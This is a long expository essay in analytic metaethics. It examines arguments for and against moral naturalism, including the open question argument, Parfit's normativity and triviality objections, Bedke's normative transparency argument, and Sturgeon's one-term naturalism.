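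In *Does Analytical Moral Naturalism Rest on a Mistake?*, Nuccetelli and Seay direct Moore's open question argument against Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. Jackson thinks we can know from the meaning of "right" that an act is right if and only if it has whatever property plays the "rightness role" in mature folk morality. Roughly, mature folk morality is what our ordinary moral views would become after enough criticism and negotiation. We then have to find out empirically which property plays that role. Moore's argument doesn't worry Jackson, because he thinks an equivalence this complicated could follow from the meanings of words without being obvious, so a question about it could seem open when it is really closed.

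Nuccetelli and Seay reply with an argument whose first example is "maximises pleasure":

1. If "maximises pleasure" could replace "right" without significant loss, we would have no a priori grounds (grounds that need no investigation of the world) to doubt that the two have the same content.
2. We do have such grounds.
3. So it is reasonable to believe that "maximises pleasure" cannot replace "right".
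4. The same goes for a great many other descriptive replacements, and for "good", "ought" and other moral words.
5. So it is reasonable to believe that descriptive words cannot replace moral words.

Nuccetelli and Seay appeal to self-knowledge to defend the claim that we have grounds for doubt. When you ask whether you mean the same by "right" as by "maximises pleasure", you compare the contents of your own thoughts, which people normally know reliably. Nuccetelli and Seay concede that people sometimes get this wrong, so they offer only a "plausibility argument" and leave Jackson and Smith to overcome the doubts. They avoid the paradox of analysis because they don't assume that every correct analysis is obvious.

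Jackson writes that once folk morality has matured, he and his allies may "dig in our heels" against anyone who still doubts that they have found rightness. Nuccetelli and Seay turn Frankena's charge against the naturalist, who they say begs the question by insisting on the equivalence without giving a reason that outweighs the doubts.

The appeal to self-knowledge works best for short phrases like "maximises pleasure", which a speaker can hold in mind and compare with "right". Nobody can do this with a predicate that people will formulate only after long debate. Nuccetelli and Seay think it is enough to test a representative number of plausible candidates, but the candidates we can test are simpler than the one Jackson expects, so it isn't clear that they are representative. The argument makes Jackson's view less likely but doesn't come close to refuting it. Philosophers still defend analytic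 naturalism. Elliott and Isserow's *Moral Kombat*, for example, defends it against the complaint that it cannot make sense of moral disagreement between communities.

### What it is reasonable to believe

Heathwood (2018), in *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity*, argues that the open question argument works against semantic naturalism about morality but fails for claims about what is reasonable to believe. Heathwood imagines someone who rejects a theory in a particular case, and asks whether this person has a false belief or has failed to grasp the concept.

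Suppose you think that pleasure, and only pleasure, is good in itself, and a colleague says that malicious pleasure is not. You will think your colleague is wrong but still understands the word "good". By contrast, someone who says that Joe is not an uncle because his sibling's child is a girl doesn't know what an uncle is.

The test also allows for analyses that are not obvious. If you are sure that bachelors are simply unmarried men and someone tells you that the pope is not a bachelor, you should conclude that their concept differs from yours, even though their mistake is easier to understand than the one about Joe. Heathwood can therefore answer the worry that Moore's argument would refute every interesting analysis.

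Heathwood then applies the test to the theory that a claim is reasonable for you to believe if and only if it is likely to be true given your evidence. Sally sees wet streets from her window. She agrees that it very probably rained, given everything she knows, but denies that it is reasonable for her to believe it did. Heathwood finds this incoherent, more like the remark about Joe than the one about malicious pleasure. So when we call a belief reasonable, we may be saying only that it is likely given the evidence, or something similar that philosophers have yet to formulate precisely.

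This was unwelcome to Heathwood, who is a moral non-naturalist. Some non-naturalists had argued that moral facts and facts about reasonable belief are alike. Hardly anyone can doubt that some beliefs are more reasonable than others, so if such facts were irreducible, it would be easier to accept that moral facts are too. Terence Cuneo defended an argument of this kind in *The Normative Web*. In *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity*, Cuneo and Christos Kyriacou reply that these concepts are much harder to analyse in descriptive terms than Heathwood thinks.

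In one of their cases, you walk into a room and see what looks like a table. You have failed to notice a small sign by the door saying that the room contains a trompe l'oeil mural of a table. It seems reasonable for you to believe that there is a table, although given all the evidence available to you, there probably isn't. Cuneo and Kyriacou suggest that the theory should mention only *relevant* evidence, meaning the evidence you ought to take into account. But then the theory contains an "ought" and is no longer descriptive.

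They raise a similar problem about "likely". If it refers to objective chance, the theory gives the wrong results. A coin with tails on both sides is certain to land tails on ten tosses in a row, but it isn't reasonable to expect this if you have every reason to think the coin is fair. If "likely" instead refers to what your relevant evidence supports, it reintroduces the "ought".

Heathwood answers that a sign you never noticed is not part of your evidence, which seems right. Heathwood also says that the probability of a claim given some evidence is an objective relation between the two, like entailment. This is less convincing, because it is hard to explain how strongly evidence supports a claim without mentioning how confident someone *ought* to be.

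If Heathwood is right, the open question test can go against the non-naturalist even for a normative word. This helps Tisthammer, because the test's result for moral words is then not settled in advance. But it also hurts Tisthammer, because "Sally ought to believe that it rained" seems true even if Sally has no interest in the weather, so it looks like the goal-independent yet descriptive ought that Tisthammer finds hard to think of.

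### Starting from a closed question

Tisthammer starts by asking whether moral oughts have only descriptive characteristics. On folk moral semantics this is a closed question, and the answer is no.

| | Moore | Tisthammer |
|---|---|---|
| Moral word | "Good" | "Ought", when it concerns obligation |
| Starting point | "Are pleasant things good?" is open | "Do moral oughts have only descriptive characteristics?" is closed |
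| Other candidates | Tested one at a time | Excluded all at once |
| From words to facts | Words with different meanings stand for different properties | If people use "ought" in the folk sense, no fact about obligation is descriptive |
| From "descriptive" to "natural" | An unstated assumption | A definition of "natural fact" and a premise about the language of science |
| Conclusion | Goodness is not natural | If people use "ought" in the folk sense, obligation is not natural |

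The two starting points are compatible, and Tisthammer's would explain Moore's. If the meaning of "ought" is not purely descriptive, we should expect "This act has descriptive quality Q, but ought I to do it?" to be an open question whatever Q is. Moore's starting point does not establish Tisthammer's, however, because Moore could find that a hundred candidates leave his question open without showing that the meaning of "good" rules out the next one.

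Tisthammer starts from a closed question and so does not need to go through definitions case by case. The argument also avoids the paradox of analysis, because it does not require speakers to recognise every pair of synonymous expressions.

The change from "good" to "ought" avoids another objection, by P. T. Geach. He argued in 1956 that "good" makes sense only together with a noun, as in "good knife" or "good bank clerk", so "Are pleasant things good?" is not a genuine question. Pigden thinks Geach is wrong and that Moore's "good" means roughly "what ought to be". But even if Geach is right, "You ought not to set cats on fire" is complete as it stands.

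Sturgeon's objection still applies, but in a different form. Moore relied on the unstated assumption that natural properties have non-moral names. Tisthammer makes a similar assumption an explicit part of the argument and defends it, so one-term naturalists can see what they have to reject.

Tisthammer's argument still faces the problem of sense and reference, which is why two-term naturalists doubt that premise 4 follows from folk moral semantics. They are right if folk moral semantics is only the claim that no descriptive phrase gives the *sense* of "ought". If it is the claim that obligation *itself* has a non-descriptive characteristic, premise 4 does follow, but people who use "ought" in this sense have already taken a position on what obligation is.

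Tisthammer's wording supports both readings. Tisthammer explains in a note that the semantics concerns sense, but infers in the main text that facts about what the moral ought *is* will not consist only of descriptive facts.

On the second reading, Frankena's complaint still applies, but in a milder form. Moore told naturalists that they had made a mistake, whereas Tisthammer's conclusion is only conditional. But the argument for non-naturalism still needs the claim that people use "ought" in this sense, and naturalists will say that this assumes what is in dispute.

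Heathwood's test makes that claim harder to defend. If it is a closed question whether moral oughts are purely descriptive, then someone who answers yes should seem not to understand "ought", just as the person who thinks Joe is not an uncle seems not to understand "uncle". But Jackson and Smith answer yes, at least for some moral words, and they seem to understand "ought" but hold a mistaken, or perhaps correct, theory.

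Tisthammer could reply that a question can be closed without being obviously closed, so competent speakers may get it wrong. This is plausible, but Jackson makes the same point to defend analytic naturalism. A non-naturalist who relies on it can no longer object to Jackson's equivalence just because it seems open to doubt.

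## Arguments that the concept of ought excludes a natural fact

Even if no descriptive phrase means the same as the moral "ought", a naturalist can still say that "ought" and some descriptive phrase express the same fact. Several non-naturalists reply that anyone who understands "ought" can tell, without investigation, that it does not pick out a natural fact. Most of them write about all normative facts, which include moral facts and facts about what people have reason to do.

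### Parfit's Normativity Objection

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued against naturalists who think rightness is identical to some natural property but that nobody could learn this just by analysing the word "right". These naturalists often compare rightness with heat, whose nature physicists had to discover.

Parfit accepted the example and drew a different lesson from it. Before modern physics, people who understood the word "heat" could have discovered that heat was the energy of molecules or a kind of substance, but not that it was a shade of blue or a medieval king. Similarly, someone who claims that rivers are sonnets cannot defend the claim by explaining that it was never meant as a definition, because anyone who understands the words can see that it is false. Parfit's Normativity Objection is that the same is true, "though much less obviously", of any claim that a normative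 fact is a natural one.

Parfit's objection goes further than Moore's open question argument. If it is an open question whether pleasant things are good, then understanding the words does not settle that goodness is pleasantness. But as Bedke (2020) explains in *What Normativity Cannot Be*, this does not show that the meanings of the words rule it out. Parfit claims that the meaning of "ought" does rule out a natural fact, which adds to the premise that oughts are prescriptive. "Water" does not mean the same as any chemical formula, but its meaning allowed for the discovery that water is H2O. Parfit thinks the meaning of "ought" does not allow for a similar discovery.

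David Copp, a naturalist, accepts Parfit's examples and adds some of his own. In a passage that Howard and Laskowski (2021) quote in *The World is Not Enough*, he agrees that the concept of rightness plausibly excludes rightness being a rocket, a mountain lion or the property of being a yellow rose. But Parfit needs to exclude every natural candidate, including the plausible ones. Copp proposes that to be right is to conform to standards that enable societies to meet their needs. This may be false, but it isn't absurd as the rocket proposal is.

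Bedke explains that the absurd proposals are category mistakes. A river is a body of water and a sonnet is a poem, so no river could be a sonnet. Rightness is a property of actions, and a rocket isn't a property of anything. But maximising happiness is a property of actions, so Parfit's examples give us no reason to deny that it is the same property as rightness.

Parfit could answer that "normative" and "natural" are separate categories, as "river" and "sonnet" are. He did think so, but this is the conclusion he set out to prove, and the examples don't support it. Anyone can tell a river from a sonnet without a theory of either, whereas philosophers cannot agree on what "natural" means. McPherson (2017), in *Explaining Practical Normativity*, argues that we should not have confident intuitions about such a technical distinction. McPherson suspects that Parfit was confident because he could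 not imagine a natural property that would explain why we ought to do anything. If some form of naturalism is true, it is probably far from obvious, so our failure to imagine it is weak evidence against it.

### The Triviality Objection

Parfit's Triviality Objection does not depend on an analogy with rivers or heat. *Cancelling Schroeder's Implicature* (2015), a blog post, illustrates it with a philosopher who holds two views:

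- You have a reason to do something just when doing it would fulfil one of your desires.
- What it *is* to have a reason to do something is for doing it to fulfil one of your desires.

The first view, that we have reason to do what would fulfil our desires, seems to be an important claim about reasons, and many philosophers reject it. But according to the second view, having a reason and fulfilling a desire are the same property. Parfit objects that the first view then cannot attribute any *further*, normative property to acts that fulfil our desires. It only attributes the same property to them again under another name. A naturalist who identifies reasons with facts about desires therefore loses the substantive claim about reasons that made the theory interesting.

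Moore made a similar complaint about hedonists who define "good" as "pleasant", and Parfit extends it to naturalists who offer no definition. He also tries to show what a naturalist has to give up, which the premise about prescriptive oughts does not do by itself. Suppose that a doctor tells you every descriptive fact about an operation and then adds that you ought to have it. You seem to learn something new from the last remark, but it is hard to see what you have learned if the remark only restates one of the earlier facts.

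Naturalists can reply that "water is H2O" is informative even though it concerns only one substance. Parfit's defender can answer that people already knew other things about water, such as that it fills lakes and puts out fires, and that the discovery connected these with its chemical structure. A naturalist about reasons could point to similar connections. But if these all hold between natural properties, Parfit can still say that we have learned nothing about what we ought to do.

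J. L. Dowell and David Sobel give a better reply, arguing that an identity statement can be informative because of what a speaker conveys by making it, and not only because of what its words mean. For example, on some theories of names, "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens" means exactly what "Mark Twain is Mark Twain" means. But someone who owns a letter signed by Clemens will learn from the first statement that a famous novelist wrote it. Likewise, someone who becomes convinced that reasons are facts about desires will start to consult their desires when they wonder what they have reason to do.

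This reply explains how naturalists can say something informative. Whether the information is *normative* depends on what is special about thinking of something as a reason. Laskowski argues in *Non-Analytical Naturalism and the Nature of Normative Thought* that Parfit tacitly makes an assumption about this that naturalists can reject. So the Triviality Objection does not refute two-term naturalism, but it requires two-term naturalists to explain what people do with normative concepts that they could not do with descriptive ones. One-term naturalists are in a better position because, as Väyrynen points out, they don't need an informative identity between a normative and a non-normative expression.

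### How we know that rightness is not a yellow rose

Copp mentioned the yellow rose to show how little Parfit's examples prove. Howard and Laskowski think even this small concession causes problems for many naturalists. They describe themselves as sympathetic to the naturalist approach, but think its defenders have taken too much comfort from the comparison with water. They turn Parfit's objection into a dilemma.

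The comparison usually relies on Saul Kripke's theory of how words like "water" get their reference. In its simplest form, the theory has three parts:

- Someone first applied the word to a sample, and later speakers refer to the same kind of stuff because their use of the word traces back to that event.
- The word has no meaning beyond the stuff it refers to.
- The word refers to that same stuff when we talk about other ways the world might have been.

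If "right" works like this, an ordinary speaker may have no idea which natural property it refers to, so Moore's questions can feel open even if naturalism is true.

Howard and Laskowski object that ordinary speakers know something about rightness without investigation, for example that it is not a yellow rose. If someone mentions "Bill" and you know nothing else about Bill, you would have to find out whether Bill is a person, a dog or a prize rose. If "right" had no more meaning than a name, we would likewise have had to find out that rightness isn't a flower. Howard and Laskowski think this consequence is absurd enough to refute the simple theory, though they don't claim that any prominent naturalist holds it in exactly this form.

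Naturalists can avoid the absurdity by adding a description to the meaning of "right". The word might, for instance, refer to whatever type of action a fully informed observer would want to perform. Roses are not types of action, so anyone who understands the word can exclude them.

The other half of the dilemma is for naturalists who take this route. Howard and Laskowski argue that if understanding moral words gives us some knowledge, it also gives us knowledge that conflicts with naturalism. Suppose it is true that we ought to maximise the balance of pleasure over pain, as the principle of utility says. Anyone who understands the principle can see that its truth doesn't depend on today being Monday or on our being in Chicago, just as anyone who understands arithmetic can see that whether seven is prime doesn't depend on the day of the week.

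Howard and Laskowski borrow a distinction from the philosopher Kit Fine. Some necessary truths hold *because of* how things are in every possible world. "Socrates exists or he does not" holds in each world because that world either contains Socrates or lacks him. Other necessary truths, such as "Socrates is identical to himself", hold *regardless of* how things are. Fine imagines God deciding which world to create. God can decide whether Socrates exists, but nothing God decides makes two and two equal four. Howard and Laskowski claim that basic moral principles belong in the same class as arithmetic, and that this is part of what the principles mean. They take natural facts to be facts about what happens where and when. It follows that natural facts cannot make moral principles true, and that we can know this from the meaning of moral words.

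Bedke accepts the first half of the dilemma, since any naturalist should be able to explain why we can exclude category mistakes. He has several objections to the second half. One is that Monday and Chicago are easy cases, and it is harder to show that competent speakers can exclude facts about pain and pleasure.

Another objection is that natural facts might make principles true indirectly. On the picture Howard and Laskowski seem to have in mind, an execution is wrong because of the principle of utility together with the natural facts of the case. But the execution, like denying Sally the vote, might instead be wrong simply because of its natural features, and the principle of utility might be true because it best summarises the pattern in such cases. Natural facts would then explain why the principle is true, although no single one of them would make it true.

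Bedke's most damaging objection is that the argument is about the wrong relation. The most straightforward form of naturalism is the view that rightness is *identical* to a natural property, and this is compatible with everything Howard and Laskowski say about principles. For example, the principle that a thing is luminous if and only if it radiates light holds regardless of circumstances, yet being luminous may just be the natural property of radiating light. In the same way, the principle of utility could hold regardless of circumstances even if rightness were identical to maximising happiness.

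Bedke seems right about this. The dilemma leaves only a reasonable demand that naturalists say what people know when they understand the word "right". This demand has little to do with prescriptivity, because "seven is prime" is also true in all circumstances and nobody thinks it prescribes anything.

### Normative transparency

Bedke thinks that anyone who wants to reach Parfit's conclusion should use a different argument, which he calls the Argument from Normative Transparency:

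1. Normative concepts have a distinctive role in thought, and they present the properties they are about as having a nature that only normative terms can characterise, such as inherent, authoritative guidance.
2. We do not need normative terms to characterise the nature of a natural property.
3. So our concepts exclude any identity between a normative and a natural property.

Some of the claims in the first premise are easy to accept. The thought "I ought to apologise" is connected with your motives and your other thoughts in a way that "apologies are common" is not. You also think of apologising as something you are to do, not merely something you would like. A naturalist can agree with all of this, because it concerns only how we think. The property we are thinking about might still be a natural one, such as being what an ideal adviser would recommend.

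A naturalist cannot accept the further claim that, in thinking of a property in this way, we grasp what the property *is*. The word "water" is different, since people can understand it without knowing what water is made of. If normative concepts are transparent in Bedke's sense, then anyone who has the concept of ought already grasps the nature of an ought, and the comparison with water fails.

This claim is stronger than the claim that oughts are prescriptive, if "prescriptive" means only that no descriptive phrase captures the sense of "ought". Transparency would take us from the sense of the word to its referent, which is the step that two-term naturalists resist in Tisthammer's argument. It would also exclude every natural candidate, including those nobody has thought of yet.

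This argument works only if the concept of ought reveals the nature of the property it refers to. It is not enough that we *think of* oughts as having inherent authority, since we might be mistaken. People used to think of whales as fish, though the animals they were thinking about were mammals. A naturalist could say that we are similarly mistaken about the nature of rightness.

But the non-naturalist doesn't have to say that only normative words can refer to normative properties. Bedke mentions an example from Matti Eklund in which aliens introduce the word "thgir" for whatever property our word "right" ascribes, but never use their word normatively. Bedke can allow this, because the aliens' word would not reveal what rightness is.

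According to Bedke, all sides should accept the second premise, since it makes only one negative claim about natural properties and doesn't define them. This is too optimistic, because one-term naturalists think some natural properties might have no adequate description in non-normative terms, and rightness could be one of them.

Bedke himself doubts the first premise. Most concepts don't reveal the nature of what they are about, so we need a reason to think normative concepts do. The best precedents come from the philosophy of mind. Mark Johnston discusses the idea that seeing canary yellow reveals the nature of that colour, and Philip Goff argues that "we know what pain is through feeling pain". Bedke thinks these comparisons give the non-naturalist only limited help. Pain is a state of mind, so it is unsurprising that people in pain know what it is, but wrongness is supposed to be a property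 of actions, which are outside the mind of the person judging them. Colours are a closer comparison, because we see them on the surfaces of things. But philosophers disagree about whether experience reveals the nature of these surface colours. If canary yellow is a way of reflecting light, we can't learn this just by seeing the colour.

It is also unclear how we could know that normative concepts are transparent. If we could know this by introspection, we would expect people who introspect to agree, but they don't. Elizabeth Anscombe mocked the "mesmeric force" of the moral "ought" and thought the word was left over from a defunct way of thinking. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons examined their own moral experiences and concluded that introspection can't settle whether those experiences are about properties in the world, let alone what kind of properties they are.

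Bedke thinks the non-naturalist should instead argue that transparency best explains why we think of oughts as having authority over us. On this explanation, we think so because oughts do have authority over us and our concepts reflect this. Some philosophers reply that we "project" our attitudes onto the world, or "gild" or "stain" it with them. These are metaphors, and Bedke says their defenders need to explain the mechanism. Otherwise, the non-naturalist's explanation might be better.

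How much this supports the first premise depends on whether anyone can find such a mechanism. Even if nobody can, it wouldn't follow that normative facts exist. Bedke says that transparent concepts would show us what wrongness is without showing us that any particular act is wrong. An error theorist could therefore accept the whole argument and conclude that we know what wrongness would be and that nothing has it.

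### The "just too different" objection

Many non-naturalists rely on a simpler idea than transparency. David Enoch says that normative facts are "just too different" from natural facts to be a subset of them, and adds that "no natural fact by itself can have normative force". Jonathan Dancy describes a stubborn feeling that facts about right and wrong, good and bad, and reasons have something in common that no natural fact could have.

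This intuition may do more to sustain non-naturalism than any explicit argument. Laskowski (2023), in *The Stuff That Matters*, cites a 2020 survey in which more than a quarter of philosophers working on these questions accepted or leaned towards non-naturalism. Laskowski thinks the main arguments for the view are too weak to explain this, and that the intuition explains it better.

Laskowski also tries to turn the intuition into an argument. If your reason to listen to a band is identical to your desire to listen to it, then there is only one thing. So either you have no reason or you have no desire, which contradicts what the naturalist said. This argument fails as it stands, because if Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, there is only one man, yet both Twain and Clemens exist. Laskowski considers a similar worry about H2O and the atoms that make it up but finds it less serious. His own answer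 is that some normative entities may not be countable, since we say that someone has "a lot of reason" to do something. The Mark Twain reply is simpler and seems to be enough.

The premise that oughts are prescriptive can sharpen the intuition that they differ from natural facts. Chappell's *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* describes the natural world as whatever we can characterise completely in purely descriptive terms, and suggests that non-naturalists find this insufficient to explain morality. On this version, oughts differ from natural facts because they are prescriptive and not purely descriptive. The intuition adds that the facts themselves differ, and not only our ways of talking about them.

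Francén and Moberger (2023), in *The limits of the just-too-different argument*, grant the intuition and argue that it leads to trouble for non-naturalists themselves. They put the argument like this:

1. Normative facts are just too different from all the uncontroversial examples of natural facts.
2. If so, normative facts are not natural.
3. So normative facts are not natural.

Suppose that natural facts are those that have causal effects. The fact that seven is prime has none, so it is not natural. Yet it has no more normative force than the fact that copper conducts electricity. So normative facts are also just too different from uncontroversial *non-natural* facts, and by the same reasoning they are not non-natural either. Since every fact is natural or non-natural, there would be no normative facts. Francén and Moberger reach the same result if natural facts are those we can discover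 empirically.

They compare this with finding evidence of an animal that breathes fire. No known mammal breathes fire, but neither does any other known animal, so you can't conclude that the animal is not a mammal. They conclude that the intuition shows at most that normative facts are a distinctive group, which could still have causal effects or be open to empirical investigation.

Tisthammer's argument avoids this problem because it depends on what descriptive language can express, not on how closely normative facts resemble other facts. But its conclusion is then only about what descriptive language can express, so oughts could be non-natural in this sense and still have causal effects.

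### What sort of authority natural facts might lack

Väyrynen asks what feature normative facts have that natural facts supposedly lack. Familiar natural facts, such as facts about fermentation or colour, don't prescribe actions. This alone doesn't show that no natural fact does, because unusual members of a group can have a feature that the usual members lack.

The feature is also difficult to specify in a way that helps the non-naturalist. Involving a standard that people can fail to meet is not enough, because chess and etiquette involve such standards, and naturalists can explain them. If the feature is that moral facts necessarily give everyone reasons, whatever people are like, naturalists can deny that moral facts have it. Many of them say that, given what human beings and their societies are like, it is no accident that nearly everyone has reason to be moral, even if an ideally coherent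 Caligula would have no such reason. Väyrynen thinks the claim that moral facts necessarily give everyone reasons is a philosophical theory that the objector has to defend, not a starting point that everyone shares.

To test the objection fairly, Väyrynen chooses a concept that carries more authority than etiquette does without assuming the non-naturalist's view. He takes it from McPherson's *Authoritatively Normative Concepts* (2017). Suppose you conclude that the moral thing is to stay and help, but that leaving with the money would be better for you. You still wonder what you ought to do, although you think you have already answered the moral and prudential questions. McPherson calls the concept you are using the *practical ought*. Its role is to settle what to do when other standards conflict.

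An ought can apply to people whatever they want and still not be the practical ought. Rules of etiquette apply even to people who don't care about them, but you can know that leaving early would be rude and still wonder whether to leave. McPherson analyses the practical ought in terms of the norms for choosing non-arbitrarily between options.

Väyrynen adopts the concept without the details of McPherson's analysis. Any "ought" ranks the available options. The moral ought ranks them by moral standards, and the practical ought by whichever standard provides a basis for a non-arbitrary choice. So judging that you practically ought to stay and help means believing that staying ranks at or near the top. Nothing in this belief requires a non-natural property. The concept doesn't specify the standard, and it leaves open whether the standard gives reasons to everyone. Naturalists still have to explain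 which property the concept picks out and how, but so do non-naturalists.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks naturalists can't make sense of authority, but it is less clearly an answer to Enoch and Dancy. They can ask what makes one ranking the *right* one to use when morality and prudence conflict, and "the right one to use" is itself a normative phrase. One-term naturalists can accept this, because they don't promise to replace normative phrases with descriptive ones. Two-term naturalists have to find a descriptive replacement. Väyrynen doesn't provide one, and he says it remains an open question whether any natural property fits the concept.

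Some philosophers would reject the test as well as the objection. Howard and Laskowski argue that the concept of authoritative normativity is not useful enough for metaethicists to keep using. If they are right, non-naturalists need another way to say what natural facts lack.

### Whether non-naturalists can explain it better

In *Explaining Practical Normativity*, McPherson takes the non-naturalist's complaint to be that no natural property could explain the authority of the practical ought. This complaint is sometimes fair. T. M. Scanlon, for example, objects to the theory that our reasons come from desires about our own desires. He asks why a desire should have special authority just because it is about another desire.

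McPherson replies that non-naturalists have no better explanation. Suppose a naturalist thinks that being obligatory *is* maximising happiness, while a non-naturalist thinks that maximising happiness makes acts obligatory by giving them a further, non-natural property. They agree about which acts are obligatory and which natural feature matters. The non-naturalist adds only a property about which we know nothing except that it is supposed to supply the authority. If that explanation is good enough, it would be unfair to demand much more of the naturalist.

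Some naturalist explanations are also plainly better than others. It is more plausible that an act is obligatory because it promotes human happiness than because powerful people approve of it, and this would be so even if the powerful approved of the right acts. McPherson imagines that Bill Gates now approves of exactly the acts that maximise happiness, and considers the theory that to be obligatory is to have Gates's actual present approval. This theory agrees with utilitarianism about which acts are obligatory, but it is a hopeless account of why anyone ought to do them. McPherson infers that the best naturalist theory, which may not exist yet, could explain far more than the theories that non-naturalists have judged inadequate.

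A non-naturalist can reply that a better explanation may still not be good enough, and that promoting happiness might seem a better one only because we already believe that we ought to promote happiness. McPherson considers a version of this reply, which requires our judgements to be about one thing when we compare two naturalist theories and about something else when we find naturalism as a whole inadequate. McPherson sees no reason why their subject would change.

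McPherson admits that non-naturalism might explain more in one case. If the acts we ought to do share no natural feature, the naturalist might have to identify obligation with membership of an endless list of acts and circumstances. Such a list explains nothing, whereas a single non-natural property would at least explain what the acts have in common. But McPherson notes that this would not trouble naturalists who think obligation is an irreducible natural property with its own causal role.

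## Naturalists who need no descriptive restatement

Tisthammer's first three premises together imply that descriptive language can state every natural fact. One-term naturalists reject this. They think it may be a natural fact that you ought not to set a cat on fire even if nobody could state that fact without using a moral word.

Nicholas Sturgeon defended this position in 2003. He was one of the Cornell realists, a group of naturalists who worked or studied at Cornell University in the 1980s. He called the assumption that non-moral terms can fully characterise moral facts "highly questionable: possibly false, and at the very least requiring defense". Jonathan Dancy named the view "one-term naturalism" in *Nonnaturalism* (2006). The name suggests that only moral terms refer to moral properties, and some philosophers define the view that way. Dancy's definition is weaker, because it leaves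 open whether descriptive language can also capture normative facts. A one-term naturalist in his sense only has to show that naturalism could be true even if descriptive language couldn't capture those facts.

### What the assumption requires

Sturgeon attacked the assumption that a property is natural only if "we have some non-ethical terminology to represent it". Väyrynen's more exact version, non-normative representability, covers all normative terms and the concepts behind them. On this version, a property is natural only if someone could in principle ascribe it in wholly non-normative terms, such as "is tubular", "has low air pressure" or "promotes survival". The terms need not exist yet, since scientists haven't named every natural property.

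A property isn't natural just because a phrase without moral words picks it out. If rightness were the Pope's favorite property, "the Pope's favorite property" would pick out rightness without using a moral word. Non-naturalists could accept this without giving up their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* has a similar example, "the subject of *Principia Ethica*", which refers to goodness.

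Chappell explains that someone who thinks of goodness as the property that Moore talked about a lot has grasped a different property, that of being a topic of Moore's, and reaches goodness only through it. The two properties have no essential connection, because Moore might have talked about something else. Väyrynen requires a term to ascribe the property "in its own right".

Eklund's alien word "thgir" fails for another reason. The aliens could introduce it only by relying on our word "right", so although it isn't a roundabout description, it is not an independent way of saying what rightness is. The same may be true of "the property with causal role R", if we need the word "right" to specify R. Väyrynen admits that he isn't sure exactly how to define "in its own right", which leaves some hard cases undecided, but the Pope and alien cases are clear enough.

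Several arguments against naturalism assume that non-normative thought can ascribe the same properties as normative thought. Bedke, for example, argues that if naturalism is true, the function of normative thought is to ascribe natural properties, which non-normative thought could do just as well. The sense of authoritative guidance that comes with thinking "I ought to" would then be dispensable. A one-term naturalist can reply that non-normative thought might not be able to ascribe these properties.

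Critics also challenge naturalists to say which natural property goodness is. Sturgeon answers that it is identical to goodness and to nothing else. The encyclopedia entry describes this answer as coherent and complete, which it is if the question is only about identity. But it doesn't explain how goodness fits in with the rest of nature.

### Reasons to doubt it

Sturgeon compares naturalism about morality with physicalism about the mind, the view that mental states are physical states. On this view, Sally's desire for tea can be a physical state even if no one could, even in principle, state "Sally wants tea" in the language of physics. So something can belong to a domain without being expressible in that domain's vocabulary. But "Sally wants tea" is already a descriptive sentence, so it is not an example of a natural fact that descriptive language cannot state. Tisthammer, who counts the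 language of psychology as descriptive along with that of physics, can accept the comparison.

Sturgeon's comparison with God's goodness is closer. If God existed and nobody could describe God's goodness without evaluative words, it would still be a metaphysical property. Sturgeon asks why a natural property should need a non-normative description if a metaphysical property doesn't. Anyone who assumes that natural properties need one has to explain why they differ in this respect, and repeating that scientists use descriptive language is not enough.

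Väyrynen adds an argument about how many natural properties there are. Every English predicate is a finite string of letters and spaces, so all possible predicates could be put on one endless list, ordered by number of characters and then alphabetically. A collection that can be listed in this way, with a place for every member, is called countable. The real numbers are not countable, because any list of them leaves some out. If physical lengths can take any value on a continuous scale, there are more possible lengths than English predicates, so some lengths have no predicate.

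Some natural properties may also be too fine-grained for human thought, such as an exact length specified to infinitely many decimal places. A length that nobody can name seems just as natural as a length of two metres, which suggests that a property need not be expressible to be natural.

These examples are a good reason to reject the assumption as it stands. They give less support to the claim that wrongness is natural, because people express wrongness every day but cannot express the unnameable lengths in any words. The one-term naturalist needs a natural property that we can express only in normative words, and the argument from counting does not provide an example.

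Väyrynen claims to have shown only that the assumption is questionable, not that it is false. He grants that whenever we can put a clear example of a natural property into words, non-normative words are probably enough, and that the assumption might best explain this. A naturalist can answer that the sample is biased. Philosophers choose examples such as fermentation and colour because nobody disputes that they are natural, which rules out normative properties such as wrongness, whose naturalness is disputed.

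### How a moral property could be natural in its own right

If a natural property doesn't need a non-normative description, something else has to make it natural. Väyrynen considers three accounts of naturalness that are prominent in metaethics. None of them makes naturalness depend on vocabulary, so a moral property could meet any of them without being restated in non-normative terms.

On the causal account, a property is natural if it plays a causal role in the natural world. What something causes doesn't depend on how we describe it. The Cornell realists compare goodness to health. We can't see health directly, as we can see redness, but we know about it through its causes, such as food and water, and its effects, such as energy and a long life. They think the same is true of goodness. Pleasure and honesty contribute to it, and human flourishing and political peace tend to result from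 it. Sturgeon argues that Hitler's evil explains both what Hitler did and why we condemn him. He also thinks we can learn something about which property it is from its causes and effects, even if we cannot define it.

Gilbert Harman argued against the Cornell realists that our own psychology explains our moral beliefs, so we do not need moral facts to explain them. The causal account may also count too many facts as natural. If God answers prayers, then facts about God have effects, but few people would call those facts natural.

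These examples also concern Hitler's evil and the goodness of honesty, whereas Tisthammer's argument is about obligation, and it is harder to see what an obligation causes. Railton suggests that a society that neglects some people's interests may be more prone to revolution, so that its failure to act rightly explains the revolt. But Railton defines acting rightly in terms of people's interests, so his explanation is already descriptive. A one-term naturalist would need a case in which wrongness explains something and no descriptive account of wrongness is available.

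Philosophers disagree about whether the Cornell realists were all one-term naturalists. According to the encyclopedia entry, they were, and they meant only this by calling their naturalism "non-reductive". The entry traces their view to the variety of good things. A healthy alien might have a body nothing like ours, and a kept promise has little in common physically with a nutritious meal. Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, instead take Cornell realists to identify each moral property with some descriptive functional property, such as maximising human flourishing, and to deny only that descriptive language could replace moral language without explanatory loss. Väyrynen lists Richard Boyd, one of the group's founders, among the two-term naturalists.

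Sturgeon is the clearest case, because he explicitly denied that naturalism implies anything about defining moral words in non-moral ones. The variety of good things supports one-term naturalism less than it may seem to. It suggests that a descriptive account of goodness would be too long to use, but the assumption that Väyrynen formulates is about what is possible in principle, and an account far too long for anyone to write could still be possible in that sense. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that the things a moral term applies to are "shapeless", meaning that they share no similarity that non-normative terms could capture. Väyrynen has argued elsewhere that a naturalist can accept this.

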